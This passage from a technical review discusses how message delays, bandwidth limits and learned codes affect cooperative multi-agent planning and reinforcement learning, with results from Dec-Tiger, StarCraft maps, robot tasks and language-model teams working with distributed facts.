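With three steps, the delayed team can listen, listen again while the first sounds are being shared, and then open a door if those sounds agreed. This is the instant team's two-step plan with one extra round of listening, which lowers its value by 2, from 10.82 to 8.82.

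In a long game, delay lowers the reward mainly by using up time. The players need 1.34 rounds of listening on average before their sounds agree. With instant messages they can then open a door, so they open one about every 2.3 steps and earn about 6.5 per step. With the delay they open one about every 3.3 steps and earn about 4 per step. Without messages, the policy that *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A* gives for 100 steps earns 170.91, or 1.7 per step.

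At 20 steps, the delay lowers the team's score by about 52 points, but even late messages raise it by up to 44 points compared with no messages. The 44 is an upper limit because the approximate search may have missed a better policy without messages. The largest gap, about 253 points, comes from not knowing the tiger's location, which neither player observes directly. Comparing agents that exchange messages with agents that see the state would therefore show a large shortfall in this game even if the messages were perfect.

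Messages can add less value in other standard problems. In FireFighting, two agents choose which of three burning houses to go to, and the reward is negative until all the fires are out, then zero. The best six-step policy without messages is worth −7.18. No information could raise that by more than 7.18, because the total reward can never be positive.

### Messages that are only sometimes late

Wireless links are neither instant nor reliably one step late. Spaan, Oliehoek and Vlassis (2008), in *Multiagent Planning under Uncertainty with Stochastic Communication Delays*, let messages arrive on time with probability p and one step late otherwise. The value then blends the two recursions:

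Q(b, a) = R(b, a) + p × F_instant(b, a) + (1 − p) × F_late(b, a)

F_instant is the future term from the first recursion, with the maximum inside the sum, and F_late is the future term from the second. Both use the blended Q for later steps, so the plan accounts for the probability that future messages arrive on time.

Spaan and colleagues calculated this value for 20-step versions of four tasks as p rose from 0 to 1. It increased steadily in all four. The rise was large in Dec-Tiger and in a task where two robots have to meet in the corner of a maze, but in GridSmall, where two agents move around a small grid, the value stayed near 5.9. Delaying messages therefore barely reduced the value in GridSmall. This does not show that a team could do without messages, because even at p = 0 every message arrives one step later.

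The corner task also shows how a plan can depend on the channel's quality. The robots' moves sometimes fail, and a robot recognises the goal only once it is there. The team earns 10 points if both robots declare their arrival after both have reached the goal, and loses points for a premature or uncoordinated declaration. A robot in the corner therefore needs to know whether its partner has arrived.

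In a small ten-step version, the robots can go around the maze clockwise, with a penalty of 0.10 per move, or counterclockwise, with a penalty of 0.15. When the channel was equally good everywhere, they went clockwise and scored 5.73 with messages always on time and 2.61 with messages always late. When Spaan and colleagues made messages late on the clockwise route only, the robots switched to counterclockwise and scored 5.22, so taking the channel into account when planning avoided most of the loss from delay.

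In the larger maze, Spaan and colleagues computed a policy for messages that always arrive on time, and its performance fell severely when messages were always late. A policy computed for messages that arrive on time half the time (p = 0.5) did well at every value of p they tried. The value calculated for perfect communication is still a valid upper bound, but the policy that achieves it may be a poor choice for a real team.

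### Longer delays

A delay of two or more steps makes the problem much harder. If messages take k steps, each agent knows the joint history up to k steps ago and its own last k observations. Oliehoek (2013), in *Sufficient Plan-Time Statistics for Decentralized POMDPs*, describes each step as similar to a k-step task without communication that starts from the most recent belief all the agents share. If k is as long as the whole task, no message arrives in time and the problem is the original Dec-POMDP.

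To choose well, an agent must consider what its teammates may have seen and done during those k steps, which depends on the policies they followed. The number of possible joint policies for the interval grows doubly exponentially with k. With one step of delay this problem doesn't arise, because the shared past already determines b. Oliehoek showed that a planner can replace the past policies with the probabilities they imply for states and recent observations, and can merge policies that imply the same probabilities. The reduction depends on the task. In Dec-Tiger without communication, 4.78 million past policies at one stage reduced to 4,520 distinct cases, while in FireFighting the 729 policies Oliehoek could check did not reduce at all.

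Spaan and colleagues use a simpler approximation for long delays. Until the messages get through, all the agents choose actions using only what they all know and ignore their more recent private observations. This keeps their actions coordinated but can waste information. In the game with fresh bits, such a team would score 0.25 per step instead of a possible 0.5. The method still beat a version that planned as if all future messages would be instant.

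### Free messages also make planning easier

Sharing observations changes how hard it is to find a good policy, as well as how good the best policy is. Pynadath and Tambe classified the problem of deciding whether a team can reach a given total reward in a limited number of steps:

| What the agents observe | No messages | Messages that may cost something | Free messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees enough to know the state | P | P | P |
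| The agents' observations together reveal the state | NEXP | NEXP | P |
| Even together, they may not reveal the state | NEXP | NEXP | PSPACE |
| Nobody observes anything | NP | NP | NP |

Each cell gives the class for which the problem is complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in that class. P contains the problems solvable in polynomial time, and PSPACE contains those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. NEXP contains those solvable in nondeterministic exponential time, and Bernstein and colleagues found that the general Dec-POMDP is complete for this class.

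When messages are free, the planner needs to find a policy for only one agent. If the pooled observations reveal the state, that agent can ignore its history. Messages make no difference in the top and bottom rows, because the agents have nothing to tell each other. A polynomial algorithm can still be slow, since the number of states is often very large.

Making planning easier can lower the team's reward. Pynadath and Tambe point out that switching off all the sensors would reduce the complexity of planning from NEXP to NP, because the plan would become a fixed sequence of joint actions, but the team would usually perform worse.

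Putting a price on messages brings the worst case back to NEXP, since a high enough price amounts to having no channel. The agents must then decide whether each message is worth sending. Suppose one agent notices that the team has reached its goal while the others may still be working towards it. STEAM, an older system for coordinating teams, sends the news if

(probability that the others haven't noticed) × (cost if they carry on) > (cost of the message)

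If the probability is 0.3 and carrying on would lose the team 10 units of reward, the agent should tell its teammates as long as doing so loses no more than 3. Pynadath and Tambe derived a more exact test, which compares the team's expected reward with and without the message over every possible course of events. By that test, STEAM sent too many messages in a significant range of tasks. But the test's running time can grow as (number of states × number of joint observations)^T over T steps. With ten of each and five steps, that is ten billion combinations to decide whether to send one message.

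## How well do learned messages replace missing information in practice?

Exact ceilings like the ones for Dec-Tiger are available only for small games. For StarCraft or a simulated robot, researchers can instead train three teams: one without messages, one with messages, and one that sees everything. The *share of the gap recovered* locates the middle score between the other two:

share = (score with messages − score without) / (score with full information − score without)

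If a team wins 40% of its games without messages, 70% with them and 80% with full information, the messages recover 30 of the 40 percentage points lost to missing information, or 75%.

The team without messages must also have trained without them, which rules out tests like NDQ's that cut the channel after training. The fully informed team also has to learn, so its score is not a true upper limit and the share can exceed 100%. When the gap is small, the share is mostly noise. In the SMACv2 battles that Bae and colleagues ran, for example, the true state raised QMIX's win rate by only 3.1 points with Terran units and 5.3 with Zerg, and NDQ's share is −81% with Terran and 75% with Zerg.

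### A hub that collects observations

In many messaging methods every agent broadcasts to every other, so traffic grows with the square of the team's size. Ding, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Spatiotemporal Information Hub*, route all messages through one central hub instead. In their method, MATCH, each agent sends the hub a list of the units it can see and their positions relative to itself. Several agents may report the same unit, so the hub merges their reports into one entry per unit. Entries can be missing because no agent saw the unit or because a message was lost, and a transformer fills them in from the other entries and the hub's recent reconstructions. Training penalises the difference between the hub's reconstruction and the true state, in addition to the usual team error.

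An agent sends the hub a query computed from its local history. The hub replies with a weighted average of the entries, rather than the whole reconstruction, and gives nearby units more weight. This reply serves as the agent's message m_i.

Ding, Lyu and colleagues tested MATCH on four StarCraft maps with the sight range cut from 9 to 2, using five random seeds. QMIX without messages failed on the two maps where an Overseer has to locate the enemy for its teammates, while MATCH did well on all four. On MMM2, a large mixed battle, MATCH sent 12.9 times less data than TGCNet, which learns who should message whom, and 9.8 times less than MASIA, which broadcasts every observation. Two other methods also sent little data but won less often.

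In tests with three levels of message loss typical of wireless networks, MATCH's win rate stayed nearly stable, but MASIA's dropped sharply because MASIA needs every agent's observation to reconstruct the state.

The ablation by Ding, Lyu and colleagues includes all three teams needed to calculate the share. On the two Overseer maps, MATCH without messages did noticeably worse than the full method, and a version whose hub held the true state did about as well as the full method. The share is therefore close to 100%, but it cannot be calculated exactly because they published only learning curves.

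However, the hub has to be reachable during play. Ding, Lyu and colleagues argue that if it fails, the agents can carry on with their local observations like any other team. Their loss tests did not test this claim, because they removed only some of the messages and left the hub running. NDQ's collapse without messages is a reason to doubt the claim.

### A common picture in every agent

In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Coordination through Common Operating Picture Integration*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2023) have each agent reconstruct the state and keep its estimate in a GRU. At each step, the agent updates the estimate from its own observations and actions and from its teammates' messages, which encode their observations and their estimates of how the state has changed. Where the agent can observe the state directly, its observation overrides the estimate. The GRU starts from the true initial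 state, which Yu and colleagues assume every agent knows.

They published all three scores for several methods on the map where an Overseer and ten Banelings hunt a Roach. In training, the Overseer and the Roach start together in one of the map's corners. In the hardest test, the Overseer starts near the middle, far from the Roach. The win rates are in per cent, with the share of the gap in brackets:

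| Team | Familiar starts | Overseer far from the Roach |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX, no messages | 62.6 | 27.8 |
| MASIA | 86.2 (69%) | 16.5 (−35%) |
| NDQ | 88.9 (77%) | 0.3 (−85%) |
| TarMAC | 91.0 (83%) | 18.6 (−28%) |
| QMIX with all teammates' observations | 94.8 (95%) | 43.2 (48%) |
| Common picture | 98.0 (104%) | 71.4 (135%) |
| QMIX with the true state | 96.6 | 60.2 |

From familiar starting positions, the three methods' learned messages recovered 69% to 83% of a 34-point gap, which is good evidence that such messages can replace most of the missing information. But with the Overseer in an unfamiliar place, all three methods did worse than a team with no messages. This is probably because the Overseer's position revealed the Roach's during training, so a message giving only the Overseer's position was enough. In the new test, that message sends the Banelings to the wrong place.

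The shares above 100% need a different explanation, because messages cannot contain more than the true state. The initial state probably explains part of the excess. Yu and colleagues note that the enemy barely moves on this map, so an agent that knows where the Roach started knows most of what it needs. In one test on a different map, where 3 Stalkers fight 5 Zealots, they switched off all messages in their trained team and the win rate dropped by about 20 points. Messages helped less or made no difference on the maps with a mostly stationary enemy. A QMIX team that received only the initial state would have separated its effect from that of the messages, but the comparison does not include one.

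In one test on the Stalker map, QMIX won 63.0% of its games without messages and only 16.2% with the true state. The share is meaningless for this test because its denominator is negative.

### How narrow can the channel be?

In many communication methods, an agent sends the same list of numbers that its own policy uses. If a designer cuts the message from 64 numbers to 4, the policy also has only 4 numbers to work with. Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Communication from Policy*, point out that shrinking the message this way mixes the effect of a narrow channel with the effect of a smaller network. Their method, SLIM, gives messages a separate encoder, so the policy stays the same size when the message shrinks.

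SLIM and four older methods were trained at seven message sizes, from 1 to 64 numbers per agent and step, with four seeds each. At 64 numbers, SLIM's agents needed 12.6 steps to find a hidden prey in the harder of two grid tasks, compared with 14.1 for the best older method and 24.8 for CommNet. As the messages shrank, most of the older methods got much worse, but SLIM's results hardly changed, apart from a small drop in a task where cars that cannot see each other have to cross a junction. Some of the performance loss that earlier experiments attributed to small messages may therefore have come from the smaller policy.

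Canesse and colleagues did not report results for a team without communication or a team with full information, so we can't tell how much of the missing information the messages replace. A flat curve could mean that sending one number per step is enough, or that the agents need little from each other.

SLIM also stores every past message and weighs them all at each step. The prey never moves, so an old report that an area is empty stays useful. At 8 numbers per step, storing messages shortened the harder search from 14.3 steps to 13.1, but it did not help at the smallest message sizes. Bae and colleagues likewise found that their language-model-written protocols mostly kept their performance with shorter messages, but the agents learned more slowly on a map where the state is hard to infer. *MUTE* (2026) trains with a full channel and removes the low-value messages afterwards. It estimates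 each message's value from the other messages alone. When the estimate also used the state, the agents sent more messages in the hallway task and on one of the Overseer maps.

### Two bits and three kinds of teamwork

A single floating-point number can hold far more than the few bits that some tasks require. Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, limited the channel to exactly two bits per decision, or one of four symbols. In each of their simulated robot tasks, one agent sees a hidden variable with four possible values and the other has to act on it:

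- A drone sees which of four sectors contains the goal, and a ground vehicle has to drive there.
- Two robot arms hold a bar, and only one of them knows the target. The other cannot observe the bar.
- Two humanoids carry an object by fixed handles, and only one knows where it should go.

The experiment compared four teams: one that was silent, one that learned its own code, one with a hand-designed sender that names the right sector, and one whose channel had no bit limit. All four used the same network design, with 25 seeds each. The agents trained with PPO, so they did not learn a summed value.

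| Task | Silent | Learned code | Designed code | No limit | Share, learned | Share, designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone and vehicle | 0.000 | 0.983 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 98% | 100% |
| Two arms | 0.494 | 0.562 | 0.936 | 0.984 | 14% | 90% |
| Two humanoids | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | no gap | no gap |

Each humanoid can feel through the handles where its partner is going, so a message adds no information. The vehicle scored zero without messages. It could have scored higher, since a scripted controller reached 0.242 without them, but the learned code's share is also 98% when measured against that baseline.

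On the two-arms task, two bits were enough for the designed code, so the learned code cannot have failed for lack of bandwidth. The learned code gained 0.068 over silence, with a margin of error of 0.163. Even Chauhan and Bera's upper bound of 0.202 for this gain would close only about 41% of the gap. RIAL, which picks its messages as actions, did better, reaching 0.691 and closing about 40% of the gap.

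Chauhan and Bera then repeated the training, starting with a receiver that had already learned to follow the designed code. The team reached 0.857, a share of 74%. The networks could therefore represent a good code and keep using it, but they could not reliably find one from scratch, the same difficulty that arose between the cashier and the barista.

Their theory also implies that the best message under a tight limit depends on what would change the receiver's choice, which can be much less than the full state. In their small exact tests, codes designed to reconstruct the state lost 47% of the value of communication at the same number of bits. MATCH and the common picture both train towards the true state, which is reasonable on a wide channel but could lose much of that value on a narrow one.

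### Messages that arrive late

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) observes that much research on constrained channels is about bandwidth, although real channels also lose and delay messages. In *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays* (2026), Gao, Liang and colleagues studied delays of one to five steps, drawn at random for each message. In their method, CDCMA, the sender predicts what it will observe over the next few steps and includes the prediction in its message. Each receiver also learns which teammates are worth asking.

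These are win rates in per cent on the two Overseer maps, averaged over four seeds. The average delays follow from the distributions that Gao and colleagues specify:

| Average delay | CDCMA, two Roaches | TGCNet, two Roaches | CDCMA, ten Banelings | TGCNet, ten Banelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 steps | 87.5 | 63.3 | 92.2 | 66.4 |
| 2.1 steps | 75.0 | 56.3 | 86.7 | 43.0 |
| 3 steps | 68.8 | 50.8 | 83.6 | 54.7 |
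| 4 steps | 63.3 | 49.2 | 73.4 | 44.5 |

A team whose messages are four steps old still wins most of its games. The enemy hardly moves on these maps, so the task resembles the version of the guessing game in which the bits stay the same, where late messages hurt the team very little. A moving enemy would be a harder test of whether old messages remain useful.

Predicting ahead helped most when the prediction covered the longest possible delay. In a predator-prey task, shorter predictions did worse because they did not reach the moment when the receiver would use them, and longer ones did worse because their errors accumulated. Agents trained only with the shortest delays also coped well with the longest, scoring −1.93 in a navigation task, almost the same as the −1.89 of agents trained with the longest delays.

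Gao and colleagues define two comparisons for a late message: how much it helps compared with no message, and how much less it helps than a timely one. Both are sensible, but a learned critic estimates them during training, and the results table includes neither a team without communication nor a fully informed team. The table shows how much performance falls as delays grow, but not how much of the gap between those two teams late messages close. Gao and colleagues also assume that requests for messages arrive instantly and that no message is lost.

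### Is anyone listening?

A message can carry a lot of information without changing what its receiver does. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish *positive signalling*, where an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, from *positive listening*, where some message changes what the receiver does.

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on simple matrix games, where each agent maximised its own reward and could send messages without penalty. The messages had no effect on the other agent, even though they predicted the sender's next action and so met the usual measures of communication. They trace this correlation between message and action to the task and the network design. When an agent computes both from the same internal features, the two can be correlated without any pressure to inform the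 other agent.

Instantaneous coordination, an older measure of listening, can be 0 even when the receiver relies on every message. It is the mutual information between one agent's message and the other's action, averaged over all situations. Suppose each agent sees one coin, the sender reports its coin truthfully, and the receiver has to say whether the coins match. The receiver says "match" half the time after "heads" and half the time after "tails", depending on its own coin, so the measure is 0.

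Lowe and colleagues propose the *causal influence of communication* instead. The tester holds the receiver's observation fixed, substitutes each possible message, and calculates the mutual information between the message and the resulting action. In the coin game, this gives the full 1 bit. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains a classifier to predict an agent's actions from the messages it received, without substituting any messages. High accuracy on this test is weaker evidence of listening, because it could also arise from both agents seeing the same prey.

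*Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls listening "a relatively weak demand", and a receiver can meet it by reacting to meaningless messages. A stricter test is to disrupt the messages of a trained team and measure the loss in reward. *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaced messages with random ones and found a significant drop. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025), setting every message to zero lowered the success rate from 31.9% to 30.3% when agents saw only part of a small grid, and from 89.4% to 88.6% when they saw all of it. The paper takes this as confirmation that the agents used their messages, but drops of 1.6 and 0.8 percentage points suggest that they used them very little, if at all.

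A large drop in reward when messages are removed is also ambiguous. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) trained agents that control different joints of one simulated robot, using a learned model of the world that included messages, and then tested them without messages. Reward fell from 2,527 to 982 on a running robot called HalfCheetah but did not fall on one version of a four-legged robot. The paper recommends training a model without messages to find out whether the task needs them. Chauhan and Bera would expect messages to matter little when agents share a body, and the HalfCheetah result may not contradict them, because the agents may simply have come to rely on messages in training.

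### Too much to read, and codes that strangers cannot read

Additional input can hurt even when it is accurate. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents that sent their raw observations did worse than every version that sent short messages in a simple language, although the raw observations contained the most information. Bae and colleagues' agents had the same problem in SMACv2. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of sharing observations disappeared when the Overseer and the Roach started together at a random place on the map instead of in a corner. QMIX then won 35.2% of its games with all teammates' observations and 37.9% without messages.

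Learned codes can also fail between agents that were not trained together. Chauhan and Bera paired senders with receivers from different successful training runs of the drone task. Success fell from 0.980 with the original partners to 0.144, below the 0.242 that a scripted vehicle achieves without messages.

Chauhan and Bera tried to align the codes from different runs, but the best alignment they could construct left at least 77% of the loss in place. Differences in how the runs assigned the four symbols, as if one cashier wrote 1 for tea and another wrote 1 for coffee, therefore seem to explain less than a quarter of the loss. This matters for value decomposition too, because an agent's Q_i is fitted to the messages its own teammates send. If a newcomer with a different code replaces one teammate, every term that depends on the newcomer's messages may be wrong.

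### Crediting the message or the network

Agents that communicate usually also have encoders, attention layers and extra training objectives, any of which could raise the score even if the messages were useless. In the navigation task, for example, MATCH's agents process each landmark and teammate as a separate item, and Ding, Lyu and colleagues credit this design for MATCH's lead. That lead is therefore weak evidence that the messages help. Their ablation on the Overseer maps is better evidence, because the compared versions differ mainly in what the hub supplies.

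The cleanest control is a team with the same network and training whose messages are constant from the first step. Chauhan and Bera's silent teams come close to this, but comparisons between a new messaging method and plain QMIX usually do not.

### Language models with divided facts

Teams of language models face a similar problem when each member holds a different fact, although they exchange text and do not learn individual values that add up to a team value. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) wrote or adapted 65 decision tasks in which the shared facts favour a wrong answer and the private facts together reveal the right one. Across 15 models, teams were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for one agent given all the facts. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, improved from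 21.7% before discussion to 67.1% after it, which closed about 59% of the gap to its full-information accuracy of 98.1%. On three of the tasks, human groups closed about 54% of their gap and GPT-4.1 about 31%. The models could use the facts once they had them, as GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6% when every agent had to disclose everything in the first round.

Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, ran the same tasks with 12 models and added a controller that decides at each turn who speaks and whether to ask for new evidence or challenge the leading answer. Average accuracy was 26% when the agents took turns and 83% with the best controller. DeepSeek-v4-Pro scored 7.7% without discussion, 43.1% with turn-taking, 95.4% with all the facts and 100% with the controller. For 11 of the 12 models, the best team with a controller matched or beat agents that had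 every fact from the start. However, those agents voted without discussion, so some of the controlled teams' advantage probably comes from having more opportunity to reason.
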